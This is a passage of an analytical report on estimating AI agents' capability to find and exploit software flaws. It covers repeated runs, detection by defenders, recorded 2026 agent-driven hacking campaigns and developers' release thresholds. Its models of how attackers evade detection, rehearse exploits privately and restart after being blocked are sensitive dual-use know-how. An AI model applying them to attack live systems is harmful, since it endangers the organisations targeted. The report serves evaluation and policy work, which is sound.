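A tool of this kind confirms that an error happens, but not that an attacker can do much with it. Carlini and colleagues think that one flaw in FFmpeg, which had gone unnoticed for 16 years, would be hard to exploit. A flaw can also be more serious than it looks. In FreeBSD, another operating system, reading the code suggested that a standard defence would make one flaw harmless, and only an attempt to exploit it showed that the defence didn't apply. Trying to build an exploit is therefore a useful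 test of severity, though a failed attempt doesn't prove that a flaw is harmless.

Flaws in permissions and business rules, such as the missing check in the online shop's order form, may produce no error to detect. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found many flaws of this kind, including ways to log in without a password, and that it can reliably distinguish what code is meant to do from what it actually does. They acknowledge that their near-perfect check does not work for these flaws. A person can confirm a login flaw by logging in without a password, but whether some other behaviour is a flaw may depend on what the developers intended.

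Without a reliable check, false reports become common. Someone ran Mythos on curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, and sent its developers five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. According to Aikido's *Mythos vs harness*, the developers judged three to be false and one to be an ordinary bug, which left one real vulnerability. Five reports are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that a "confirmed" label can reflect only the model's own judgment. The security company Palo Alto Networks saw a false-positive rate of about 30% when it searched its products with Mythos and two other models, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). The rate fell as the company trained the model on the systems it was searching.

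### Pooling several runs

A single run usually misses most of the flaws in a large program. Vercel's *DeepsecBench* tests models on a private codebase with 231 known flaws. The best of its 25 results was 30.7% of them, and 20 were below 20%. Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* covers one type of flaw. In that test, 70% to 90% of most models' reports were correct, but GLM-5.3 and some others found only 13% to 17% of the flaws.

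Running a model again can find some of the vulnerabilities it missed the first time. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, describes a test in which Aikido ran ten models three times each on 32 recently disclosed vulnerabilities. For most of the models, combining the three runs substantially increased the number found, because one run would start in a different part of the code and find a flaw that another had missed. The test used 11.7 billion tokens, or about 12 million each time a model was run on a vulnerability. PentesterLab adds that greater coverage also means more findings to check.

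Different runs often find the same real flaws, but their mistakes can differ. In a hypothetical program with 20 flaws, each run might have a 30% chance of finding each flaw and also produce four false reports, which are different every time.

| Runs combined | Real flaws found | False reports | Share of reports that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6.0 | 4 | 60% |
| 3 | 13.1 | 12 | 52% |
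| 10 | 19.4 | 40 | 33% |
| 30 | 20.0 | 120 | 14% |

Three runs find more than twice as many real flaws as one run and require a modest amount of extra checking. Going from ten runs to thirty adds 80 false reports and finds the last real flaw if the first ten runs missed it. If several copies of the model make the same mistake, there are fewer distinct false reports to check, but the repeated mistake looks more convincing.

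Keeping only the reports that most runs agree on is a poor way to remove false ones when most runs miss any given flaw. In the example, each flaw has a 21.6% chance of turning up in at least two of three runs, so the vote would keep 4.3 real flaws on average, fewer than the six that a single run finds.

Of Echo's 121 distinct issues, 100 each came from only one model, 20 from two, and one from all three. Requiring at least two models to agree would have kept only 21 issues, so it would have discarded at least 10 of the 31 that Echo confirmed at High severity. Testing each report separately avoids these losses but costs more.

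### How quickly the returns diminish

Research on fuzzing gives the clearest evidence of what happens as a search grows. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran two leading fuzzers on almost three hundred open-source programs. They found that each additional flaw within a fixed time required an exponential increase in the number of machines. In rough terms:

additional flaws ≈ constant × log₂(new number of machines ÷ old number)

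If doubling the machines finds one more flaw, finding two more takes four times as many machines, and finding ten more takes 1,024 times as many. Finding the same flaws sooner takes far fewer extra machines, since doubling the machines halves the time. Böhme and Falk simulated thousands of machines by compressing the timing of their recorded runs. This assumes that machines can share discoveries instantly, so a real search would need more machines.

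They illustrate the law with Google, which used 25,000 machines for fuzzing. Suppose these machines have stopped finding anything, and Google then uses 100 times as many for a month, finds five critical flaws and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer would need another hundredfold increase, to 250 million machines, to find at most five more in a month.

AI agents may not follow the same law. They can choose where to look and learn as they go, and in Anthropic's 45-agent search the rate of discovery stayed roughly constant. But that search used 27 million tokens, which is small for a serious attacker, so the rate could still fall in a longer one. It might fall sooner in the OpenBSD search, because the agents there started with the most promising files, and another thousand runs would probably find less.

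Changing the method can find more flaws than adding computers. In Team Atlanta's test on 54 known Java flaws, more fuzzing found no additional flaws, but adding AI agents found some. The fuzzer never reached the relevant code for 46% of the flaws, and for another 39% it reached the code but couldn't trigger the flaw. Half of the targets reached 95% of their final code coverage within 15 minutes, so the remaining hours of fuzzing added little coverage for them.

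Returns diminish again among the systems with agents, as the team's costs show.

| System | Flaws exploited | Total cost | Average per flaw | Each extra flaw, compared with the row above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agents with GPT-5-nano | 27 | $182 | $7 | – |
| Agents with GLM-5 | 35 | $392 | $11 | $26 |
| Agents with Gemini-2.5-Pro | 41 | $2,700–$3,000 | $66–$74 | About $400 |

(The total for Gemini-2.5-Pro comes from Team Atlanta's range of costs per flaw for leading models.) The average cost per flaw was $66 to $74, but the last six cost about $400 each. An attacker with many possible targets would probably choose one of the cheaper systems, while one determined to break into a particular program might be willing to pay for the last six.

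An evaluator can estimate the price of the next flaw from the flaws that only one run has found. *STADS* (2018) treats software testing like the discovery of species, in which the rare species seen so far hold almost all the information about those still unseen. If nearly every flaw has turned up many times, few are likely to remain within the agents' reach. If most have turned up once, there are probably many more. A standard formula, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, makes this precise:

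expected new flaws in the next run ≈ flaws found by exactly one run ÷ number of runs

Suppose 1,000 runs with the same instructions cost $20 each and together find 50 distinct flaws, 30 of which appear in only one run. The next run should find about 30/1,000, or 0.03, new flaws, so the next new flaw will cost about $667, compared with an average of $400 so far. The formula needs repeated runs over the same code. It doesn't work for a single sweep in which every agent reads a different file, because each flaw then has little chance of turning up twice.

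The price can also fall suddenly when a better model arrives. The security company AISLE argues in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* that each improvement in AI makes it possible to find some flaws that were previously undiscoverable, and exposes a new set of difficult ones behind them. A forecast based on one model's diminishing returns could therefore be badly wrong about the software's safety a year later, even if it is right about that model.

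### Estimating how many flaws remain

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back, then catching a second batch. If they mark 100 fish and a fifth of the second batch have marks, the original 100 were probably about a fifth of the population, so the lake holds about 500. This method is called capture-recapture. For two searches of the same software, it gives:

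estimated total = flaws found by search A × flaws found by search B ÷ flaws found by both

Anthropic's published results for its 45-agent team and its independent agents can serve as an illustration. The team found 266 flaws, "roughly half" of them in the projects' core code, taken here as 133. The independent agents searched only that code and found 21 flaws, of which the team had also found 12, or 57%. If the team found the same share of all the flaws in the core code, the total is 133 × 21 ÷ 12, or about 233. The two searches together found 142 of these, which would leave about 91 undiscovered.

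The independent agents searched only the core code, so using all 266 of the team's flaws would wrongly give a total of about 466. Even the correct calculation is imprecise because the smaller list has only 21 flaws. The 95% confidence interval for the team's share is 34% to 78%, which gives a total of about 170 to 390.

A bigger problem is that the two searches used the same model. The formula assumes that a flaw found in one search is no more likely than any other to be found in the second. But copies of one model tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones, so the lists overlap too much and the estimate of the total number of flaws is too low.

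The error can be very large. Suppose a program has 100 easy flaws, each of which a search finds half the time, and 900 hard ones, each of which it finds 1% of the time. Each of two searches will find about 59 flaws, and about 25 of those will be found by both. The formula then gives an estimate of about 139 flaws, when the program has 1,000.

Anthropic's team found flaws at a steady pace, which is another hint that 233 is too low. If the team had found 57% of the flaws it could find, its rate of discovery should have fallen by more than half, unless the agents were getting better at searching. This is only weak evidence, because the agents did build tools and specialise as they worked, and the steady rate also includes flaws outside the core code.

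Other errors make the estimate too high. False reports rarely match between searches, so they lengthen the lists without increasing the overlap. If a tenth of the reports on each list were false and none of those matched, removing them would lower the estimate from 233 to about 189. Failing to recognise that two reports describe the same flaw also inflates the estimate. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* rejects capture-recapture for fuzzing because it is unclear which reports are duplicates and the searches are not independent.

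Evaluators can test such an estimate before relying on it. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes two checks for similar estimates of how much code a fuzzer can reach. The first is to try the method on artificial programs where the right answer is known, and the second is to divide the same data into different units and see whether the estimates agree. For a search by agents, evaluators could plant flaws in a private program, then compare estimates based on single runs with those based on groups of ten.

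Even an accurate estimate would cover only what the search could have found. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) argues that a fuzzer's results apply to an attacker with a similar fuzzer but not to one with a different kind of tool. Echo's three models found so few of the same issues that an estimate based on one model would poorly predict what an attacker using another could find.

### Can small models find the same flaws?

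AISLE challenged the importance of Anthropic's discoveries by testing whether much cheaper models could make them. According to its *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, the company isolated the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had publicised and showed it to small open-weight models. All eight models detected the FreeBSD flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. Another small model worked out the core of the OpenBSD flaw. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* explains that if cheap models can do the same work, Anthropic no longer has a case for restricting access to Mythos Preview.

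The main reply is that AISLE had already done much of the search by selecting the code. An agent given all of OpenBSD has to decide which of thousands of files to examine and recognise that most contain nothing serious.

According to Positive Technologies' *AI Code Review*, only one of the small models correctly judged patched code safe in all three tries. Another did so twice, another once, and the rest never did. A model that calls the code vulnerable both before and after the repair hasn't shown that it understands the flaw.

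This matters much more when the model searches a whole program. Suppose the program has 5,000 pieces of code, and only one has a serious flaw. A small model always flags that piece, but it also flags 20% of the safe ones. If each piece is 2,000 tokens long, reading the whole program costs about $1.10 at $0.11 per million tokens. But the model produces about 1,000 false alarms, and a person spending an hour on each would need about six months to check them.

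Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* made the test somewhat harder by giving models the entire file that contained the OpenBSD flaw. Five models had eight tries each, and none produced a completely correct finding. Qwen 3.6-plus came closest, identifying the right function in all eight tries but making it the main finding only once. Three of the five were leading models, so this result doesn't show that small models are especially bad at the task. Semgrep also used a simple prompt, whereas Anthropic's agents could run the software and test their ideas.

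A model's size did not reliably predict whether it would find a flaw, even when the relevant code was isolated. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that GPT-OSS-120b reconstructed the entire OpenBSD flaw in a single run, while Qwen3 32B, which had done well on FreeBSD, classified the code as safe. In separate tests by the security company Vidoc, Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced the flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time.

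AISLE's objection is more persuasive where software can check the answers. An automatic test can reject a thousand false alarms about memory errors for little money, if the system can also produce inputs that trigger the real errors. A cheap model may then make up for a low success rate with more runs.

Echo's test is better evidence than tests on isolated snippets because all the models had to search the same projects. Mitchell reports that Mythos 5.1 produced the most validated findings overall and cost $303. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, cost $22 and found validated issues that Mythos 5.1 missed, though it was the least reliable of the three at judging what an attacker could exploit. Echo could have run GLM-5.3 about 14 times for the price of the Mythos search. Comparing the results of those runs with the Mythos search, with checking costs included, would show whether the cheaper model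 can find as many real flaws for the same money.

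## Judging what carries over to attacks on live systems

Failed attempts on a private copy of a program use up only tokens, but on a live network they may alert the defenders, who can then lock the attacker out. Pass@k doesn't account for this risk, because it is calculated on the assumption that every planned attempt will take place. Most of the tests described so far rely on the same assumption, including Zero Energy, where nobody was defending the network.

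### A simple model of detection

Suppose each attempt on a live network has a 2% chance of success and a 10% chance of ending the campaign because the defenders notice and shut the attacker out. Of every 100 attempts, on average, two succeed, ten end the campaign and 88 fail without consequence, so the attacker can try again. Only the first twelve matter to the final result. Two of those twelve are successes, so the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is 2/12, or about 17%. If p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and q is the chance that it ends the campaign:

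chance of eventual success = p ÷ (p + q)

For an attacker who plans at most k attempts, the chance is slightly lower:

chance of success within k attempts = p ÷ (p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)^k]

The table compares this with attempts on a private copy, where q is zero.

| Attempts planned | Private copy | Live network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 12% |
| 50 | 64% | 17% |
| 100 | 87% | 17% |
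| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 17% |

The average campaign in this example lasts about eight attempts, so an attacker who has paid for a hundred will rarely get to use them all.

Detection matters most when the success rate is very low. An attacker with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt can expect to succeed on a private copy after a few thousand attempts. On a live network with a 10% chance of being shut out on each attempt, the same attacker has only a 1% chance of ever succeeding.

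Because the result depends on the ratio of p to q, an agent that is harder to detect can be as dangerous as a more capable one. Doubling the success rate from 2% to 4% raises the eventual chance of success to 29%, and so does halving the detection rate from 10% to 5%. An evaluator who records only successes would miss the drop in detection.

Evaluators have far better data on p than on q. If p is between 1% and 3% and q is between 2% and 20%, the eventual chance of success could be anywhere from 5% to 60%. To narrow that range, an evaluator can have a real security team defend the network during the test, and record when the team notices each attempt and whether it stops the attempt. The result will apply only to similar defenders. A bank with staff watching its network day and night will have a higher q than a school with one technician, even against the same agent.

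### What breaks the model

The formula assumes that p and q stay the same from one attempt to the next. But agents can learn from their failures, which raises p, and defenders who have seen something suspicious may watch more closely, which raises q. Some targets also have no weakness that the agents can exploit, so p is zero for them however well the agents avoid detection. An average success rate across many targets is therefore as misleading here as it was for pass@k.

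An attempt's length also affects q. If defenders have a 5% chance of catching an agent in any given hour, a 15-hour attempt has a 46% chance of finishing unnoticed, and a five-hour attempt has a 77% chance. A faster model can therefore be harder to stop even if it succeeds no more often on an undefended network.

In the model, attempts happen one after another, but fan-out lets an attacker start a hundred at once. If they all finish before anyone reacts, the chance of success returns to the 87% in the table. But a hundred agents are easier to detect than one, and automatic defences can react within seconds. Whether running agents in parallel helps on a live network therefore depends on how quickly the defenders respond.

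An attacker who is detected and blocked may return from another internet address an hour later. If the attacker can start over five times and the defenders learn nothing in between, the chance of at least one success rises from 17% to 60%. With ten fresh starts, it reaches 84%. Defenders can prevent most of that increase by repairing the weakness after the first detection.

Attackers can also do part of the work in private. Suppose an attack needs an exploit, and each attempt by agents to build one on their own copy of the software has a 2% chance of success. A hundred attempts give an 87% chance of obtaining one. If using the exploit on the live network then has the 17% chance of success from the example, the whole attack has about a 14% chance. But if private rehearsal raises the success rate of each live attempt from 2% to 20%, the live stage has a 67% chance and the whole attack 58%.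 Evaluators should therefore use pass@k for the stages an attacker can carry out in private, and apply the detection model only to those that touch somebody else's network.

The formula counts an attack as successful as soon as the agents get in. If the aim is to steal data or disable a company's computers, defenders may still have time to stop the agents, so the formula overstates the chance of serious harm.

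The model's biggest limitation is that it covers only one target. An attacker shut out by one company can move on to the next. If the chance of breaking into each company is 17%, an attacker who targets 1,000 companies would be expected to break into about 170. The defences would protect most of the companies, but they could stop the campaign only if the first companies to notice the attack warned the others in time.

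### AI agents and professionals on a university network

Few studies have tested agents on networks that people were using. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) had AI agents and ten security professionals look for vulnerabilities in a university's computer science networks, which contained about 8,000 machines. The researchers paid each professional $2,000, gave them an account with a student's permissions and asked them to work for at least ten hours.

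The researchers also built their own scaffold, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising agent hands tasks to sub-agents and a separate component tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. One version used only GPT-5, and the other used a mix of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The researchers counted only the first ten hours of each run and scored every valid finding for technical difficulty and severity.

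| | Place among 15 | Valid findings | Share of reports that were valid | Cost per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best professional | 1st | 13 | 100% | – |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 2nd | 9 | 82% | $59 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 7th | 6 | 55% | $18 |

The mixed version of ARTEMIS placed second partly because of how the findings were scored, since two professionals had more valid findings. The paper's abstract compares a cost of $18 an hour with $60 for a professional, but the $18 version placed seventh. The mixed version, which beat nine of the ten professionals, cost about as much per hour as a professional.

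Six existing agent systems did worse. Three found nothing because they refused the task or stalled, and only one of the other three outscored any of the professionals. GPT-5 ranked seventh when run in ARTEMIS, eleventh in OpenAI's own scaffold and last in another, so the choice of scaffold mattered on a real network too.

ARTEMIS benefited from working in parallel. When a scan turned up something interesting, it immediately sent a sub-agent to investigate, whereas one professional noted a vulnerable server and never returned to it. But ARTEMIS averaged just under three active sub-agents at a time and never had more than eight, so the study provides little evidence about what hundreds would achieve.

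The professionals were better at following up their findings. The best of them used one weakness to get further into the network, while ARTEMIS tended to report a flaw and move on, and in one case it missed a much more serious flaw on the same system. Lin and colleagues later gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed. With the hints, it found each flaw at least once, which suggests that its main difficulty was identifying what to look for. More attempts might partly make up for that, but on a defended network each one would add to the risk of detection.

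ARTEMIS made false reports much more often than the professionals did, with 7 of 22 reports wrong across its two versions, compared with 2 of their 71. In one case, it reported that logins had succeeded when they had failed. In a real attack, an agent that made such a mistake might spend hours on a plan that can't work, giving the defenders more chances to notice it.

The study can't show how often the university's IT staff would have noticed the agents, because they knew about the test and approved flagged actions that they would normally have blocked. In terms of the model, the researchers measured something close to p on a real, untidy network, with q held near zero. Future studies could keep the same safeguards and still estimate q by counting the flagged actions and recording what the agents had achieved before the first one.

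The study also used small samples, testing ten professionals and running each version of ARTEMIS once. The models all date from 2025, and those available in December 2026 are far stronger. Repeating the study with these newer models would probably rank the agents higher, but it would still need real defenders to show how the agents would fare in an attack.

### What investigators have documented

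Real attacks face working defences, but outsiders see only part of what happened. Investigators have described three recent campaigns in enough detail to compare. GreyNoise, a company that watches attackers through a worldwide network of sensors, reported one against PaperCut, a program that schools and companies use to manage printing. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters story, covers a campaign against online shops that Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge uncovered. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) covers the third, found by TrendAI, the business-security division of Trend Micro, in which an attacker used the tool CyberStrikeAI mainly against targets in Japan.

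| Campaign in 2026 | Agents | Targets | Known victims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PaperCut, 31 August to 2 September | "Hundreds" | 1,005 addresses on an early list | At least 440 servers, with 395 organisations identified |
| Online shops, from 25 September | No count | More than 1,200 sites | More than 100 companies |
| CyberStrikeAI, October | 44 | At least 19 organisations | No count |

In the PaperCut campaign, the scale came from attacking more targets. An attacker, probably a Russian speaker, used AI to build exploits for two flaws that PaperCut had made public four days earlier, and rehearsed part of the attack in a private lab. The attacker first broke into a real target just under four hours after starting work. The next morning, the agents got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 within the first hour.

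At that speed, the agents can hardly have worked out a new approach for each victim. According to GreyNoise's timeline, the attacker had built an ordinary program the day before to run the attack on many servers at once. That program probably did most of the repetitive work, so the "hundreds" of agents don't imply hundreds of attempts at each server. A single value of q can also mislead here, because no human team could have responded within 26 seconds but automatic defences could. A web firewall did stop at least one of the attempts.

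Breaking into a server was much easier than taking over the network behind it. The agents collected login details from 280 of the 440 servers, but took full control of the Windows network at only 12 of the 395 organisations. One likely reason is that the victims all ran the same program, which the attacker could practise on beforehand, while their networks all differed. The 12 may understate what the agents could do, because the attacker hadn't followed up on every break-in. Where the agents took full control, they did so in 5 to 144 minutes.

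The campaign against online shops combined many targets with long attempts at each. A Chinese-speaking hacker gave the agents fewer than 100 characters of instructions, and by mid-October they had broken into about 8% of the sites they had tried. A successful break-in typically took around 23 hours. If failed attempts took as long, the agents were attacking about 55 sites at a time. Fagerland estimated the cost at roughly $5,000, or about $50 per victim and $4 per site tried.

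Some of these victims may have lost very little. Home appliance maker SharkNinja told Reuters that the agents had reached a separate site containing only product support information. Farm equipment maker Deere had no indication that the agents had accessed anything sensitive. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker had taken overall.

The typical time of 23 hours comes only from attacks that succeeded, so it doesn't show that the defenders were barely watching. If every site had a 10% chance per hour of stopping the agents, about 9% of attacks would still last that long, which is close to the 8% that succeeded. The other 1,100 or so sites may have stopped the agents or had no weakness the agents could exploit, and some of the attacks may have been unfinished. An evaluator would need to know how many there were of each before using the 8% to estimate p or q.

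CyberStrikeAI's 44 agents divided the stages of an attack among themselves, from the first search for weaknesses to the final report, so the number of agents doesn't show how many times they tried each target. In a short period, they probed at least 19 organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan, and produced a report on each in the same format. This also looks like an effort to cover more targets. Without a count of break-ins, it is evidence that an attacker automated the process, but only weak evidence that the process worked.

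Google's findings from November are broader. Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, reports that criminals and advanced persistent threats, which are hacking groups that often work for governments, are increasingly using generative AI. Some use several agents together to move through multi-stage attacks faster. These findings support the view that the practice is spreading and speeding attackers up, but they don't establish how many agents or victims were involved, or whether the agents made more attempts at each target or attacked more targets.

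### Greater volume or greater skill?

The number of victims can rise tenfold without the attackers becoming more skilled. An attacker who breaks into 8% of the sites they attack will get into about 10 out of 120, or about 100 out of 1,200. To show that skill has increased, investigators would need to see a higher success rate against similar targets, the use of previously unknown flaws, or break-ins at organisations that had kept such attackers out before.

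The evidence for greater volume is strong. One person with about $5,000 attacked more than 1,200 sites in three weeks. The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026) reports that investigators had found about 1,000 suspect servers since October. That figure doesn't measure the number of attackers, since one attacker can run many servers, or the number of successful attacks. Still, an operation on that scale is hard to explain as a few isolated experiments.

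Most of the evidence about methods suggests that attackers are using familiar ones. Trend Micro's *ARTEXだけではない* (2026), the Japanese account of TrendAI's investigation, finds that attackers still get in through faulty settings and outdated systems exposed to the internet. TrendAI describes the work as "looking for unlocked doors" with a larger workforce. The investigation also covered two other attackers' servers and found similar evidence there. One operator, whom TrendAI called experienced, ran at least six campaigns in ten months and used AI only to develop tools and scripts.

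The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reached a similar judgement on 24 November 2026, as CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The centre had seen a marked rise in attacks with AI agents since September, but judged them to be faster, cheaper and more persistent rather than novel. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The greater persistence, like the 23-hour break-ins, suggests that cheap agents also let attackers spend longer on each target. A weakness too tedious for a human attacker to look for may therefore no longer be safe to leave unfixed.

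There is some evidence that the agents were skilled. In the campaign against online shops, agents found no weakness in a large company's main application, but they then found a subtle one in a related system and got in after hours of trial and error. This impressed Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly three decades. The PaperCut attacker's AI turned newly published flaws into working exploits within hours, which also takes expertise. Both campaigns are good evidence that an attacker can now buy skilled work cheaply, but neither shows agents doing something a human expert could not have done.

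The agents also made mistakes. The PaperCut attacker had listed 28 countries to avoid, but 20 of the 440 compromised servers were in those countries, and GreyNoise doesn't know why.

Skilled attackers may well be under-represented in this record. Fagerland found the campaign against online shops because the hacker had left the software controlling the agents visible on the internet, and TrendAI's three cases came from exposed servers too. Attackers who hide their systems well are less likely to appear in such investigations, and they may also choose better-defended targets.

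The PaperCut attacker used a DeepSeek model, and the hacker attacking online shops appears to have combined DeepSeek with Anthropic's Claude Code. Neither case shows what an attacker could do with a model as strong as GPT-6.2 Astra that had no safeguards. The lack of documented break-ins at well-defended organisations is therefore only weak evidence that such a model would fail against them. Testing it on a cyber range with an active security team would provide better evidence, because the evaluator would know how many attempts the agents made and which ones the defenders stopped.

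## Using the estimate to set thresholds and access rules

Once a developer has estimated what a model can do, it has to decide whether to release the model, to whom and with which safeguards. The leading developers publish thresholds for this purpose. Each threshold describes a capability, such as breaking into well-protected systems without human help, and the safeguards a model with that capability needs.

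OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model at the High level removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, and needs strong safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs strong safeguards during development. The framework aims to prevent "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

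Before running automated tests, OpenAI decides which scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. No score triggers a decision automatically. Experts may investigate further after the tests. A group of company leaders then weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's top management decides.

### Why OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says a model reaches the Critical threshold if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and build, without human intervention, "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many critical real-world systems that have been hardened (given extra defences). The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. This wording has barely changed since April 2025, but *OpenAI is rewriting its safety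 rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version of the framework was coming.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. Without waiting to confirm the rating, it tightened security and paused internal Astra work that didn't meet the new requirements. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), judged its new safeguards sufficient, and released the model two days later. OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for halting further development until the company has specified safeguards for this level. OpenAI delayed only parts of Astra's development, though the rating was still provisional at the time.

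The benchmark evidence is strong but partly contaminated. On ExploitBench, Astra scored 100% across 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The score counts everything a model achieves in five attempts at each flaw, and OpenAI suspects Astra remembered some of the material. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI then built a version from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it discovered and used two zero-days. In another internal test, with 22 challenges based almost entirely on zero-days, Astra solved ten and Sol solved one.

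OpenAI's experts also supervised Astra as it attacked a widely used browser and an operating system in a laboratory. The model could use up to 64 subagents, and the experts were not allowed to give it ideas. After 29 hours, it produced a working attack on the browser that included a sandbox escape. The experts then found that the copy of the browser being tested lacked some of the defences in the official release, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt its exploit. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user account to full control within 12 hours.

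These results are the most relevant to the threshold, but OpenAI doesn't report how many times it ran each test or what the runs cost. Astra is probably quite reliable if it succeeded on its only attempt at each target, but an attacker might need far more computing to repeat the results if they were the best of 50 attempts. OpenAI also didn't compare the 64 subagents with a single agent, so we don't know how much the extra subagents helped.

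Two targets are weak evidence for a claim about "many" systems. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target in its own tests, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven Elite challenges. But if Astra made only one attempt at each challenge, seven failures would still be consistent with an average success rate as high as 35%.

The missing numbers matter less for Astra, which OpenAI placed above the threshold, than they would for a model below it. OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what a model can do, so more attempts could move a model's result above the threshold but not below it. OpenAI rated Sol High rather than Critical, so readers have more reason to ask how many attempts Sol had.

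### What the rules require

OpenAI's framework calls for tests that approximate what the attackers in its threat model could get out of a model. These tests should use the highest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds "alert thresholds", meant to warn the company before a model reaches a critical level. Google also acknowledges that others may work much harder to draw out a model's abilities than Google does when assessing the risk.

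The thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) include two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings and one for automated research. None of them is specific to cyberattacks. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail in advance the evaluations that will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It asks developers for a strong argument that the risk is low.

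Anthropic includes costs or resources in some of these thresholds. A model can meet the automated research threshold by replacing all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold for new biological and chemical weapons is based on a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars. A cyber threshold could similarly specify an attacker and a price.

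The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, comes closest to addressing fan-out. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, their tests should draw out as much capability from a model as realistic misusers could, and evaluators should have enough computing power for long, parallel and repeated runs.

| Rule | Number of attempts | Budget | Teams |
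| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Not set | Highest model settings, no amount | Best available scaffolds, no team size |
| Google | Not set | "Appropriate" computing, no amount | "Appropriate" scaffolds, no team size |
| Anthropic | No advance detail | No advance detail for cyber tests | No advance detail |
| EU code | Repeats, no number | Enough for long runs, no amount | Parallel runs, no team size |

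A token limit that seemed generous in April 2025 would be too low for the models of late 2026, which is a good reason not to write numbers into a framework. But a developer could still choose the numbers before each test and publish them with the result. Vague rules may also become harder to enforce. Since August 2026, as Riegler and colleagues explain, the European Commission has been able to request information about the most powerful general-purpose models, evaluate them and restrict their availability. A company and the Commission could test the same model with different budgets and disagree about whether it is dangerous.

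### One model on both sides of a threshold

Suppose a policy counts a model as dangerous if it can be expected to break into at least five of ten hardened test systems. A hypothetical model has a 10% chance per attempt against each of two systems, a 2% chance against each of five, and no chance against the other three. Each attempt costs $50.

| Attempts per system | Systems broken into, on average | Total cost | Above the threshold? |
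| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.3 | $500 | No |
| 10 | 2.2 | $5,000 | No |
| 100 | 6.3 | $50,000 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 7.0 | $500,000 | Yes |

With one attempt per system, there is a 73% chance that the evaluator sees no successes and concludes that the model is far below the threshold. The same model crosses the threshold at 46 attempts per system, which cost $2,300 per system, and is clearly above it at 100.

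Both evaluators have applied the policy correctly, because it doesn't say how many attempts to allow. If the policy added "for no more than $5,000 per system", the model would be above the threshold. With a limit of $1,000, the model would break into only 3.4 systems on average and stay below the threshold. The budget can therefore decide the outcome as much as the threshold does.

### Whose budget should the test use?

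One option is to test at the budget of a likely attacker. This ties the result to a specific threat and avoids restricting a model because of attacks that nobody would pay for. Restrictions also hinder defenders. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate security work.

It is hard to decide who the likely attacker is. The hacker who attacked online shops in autumn 2026 spent about $4 per site, which wouldn't pay for one attempt in the example above. But OpenAI's definition of severe harm involves damage on a scale few criminals have ever caused. The relevant attacker for that threshold may be a government or a large criminal group, which could spend millions on one target. The "likely attacker" should therefore be one likely to cause the harm the threshold covers, rather than a typical attacker.

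An evaluator could instead test at the highest budget it can afford. The main argument for this is that attackers' budgets are hard to observe and buy more each year. AISI found that, on tasks both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost $0.28. On tasks like these, $5,000 spent on the newer model would achieve as much as about $223,000 spent on the older one. A developer that cleared a model by assuming an attacker would spend $5,000 could soon find its estimate out of date.

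The largest budget an evaluator can afford depends on the evaluator's wealth, which has nothing to do with the threat. A rich company and a small institute could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. If a threshold ignores cost, a very large budget can also put almost any capable model above it, so it no longer helps decide which models need the strongest safeguards.

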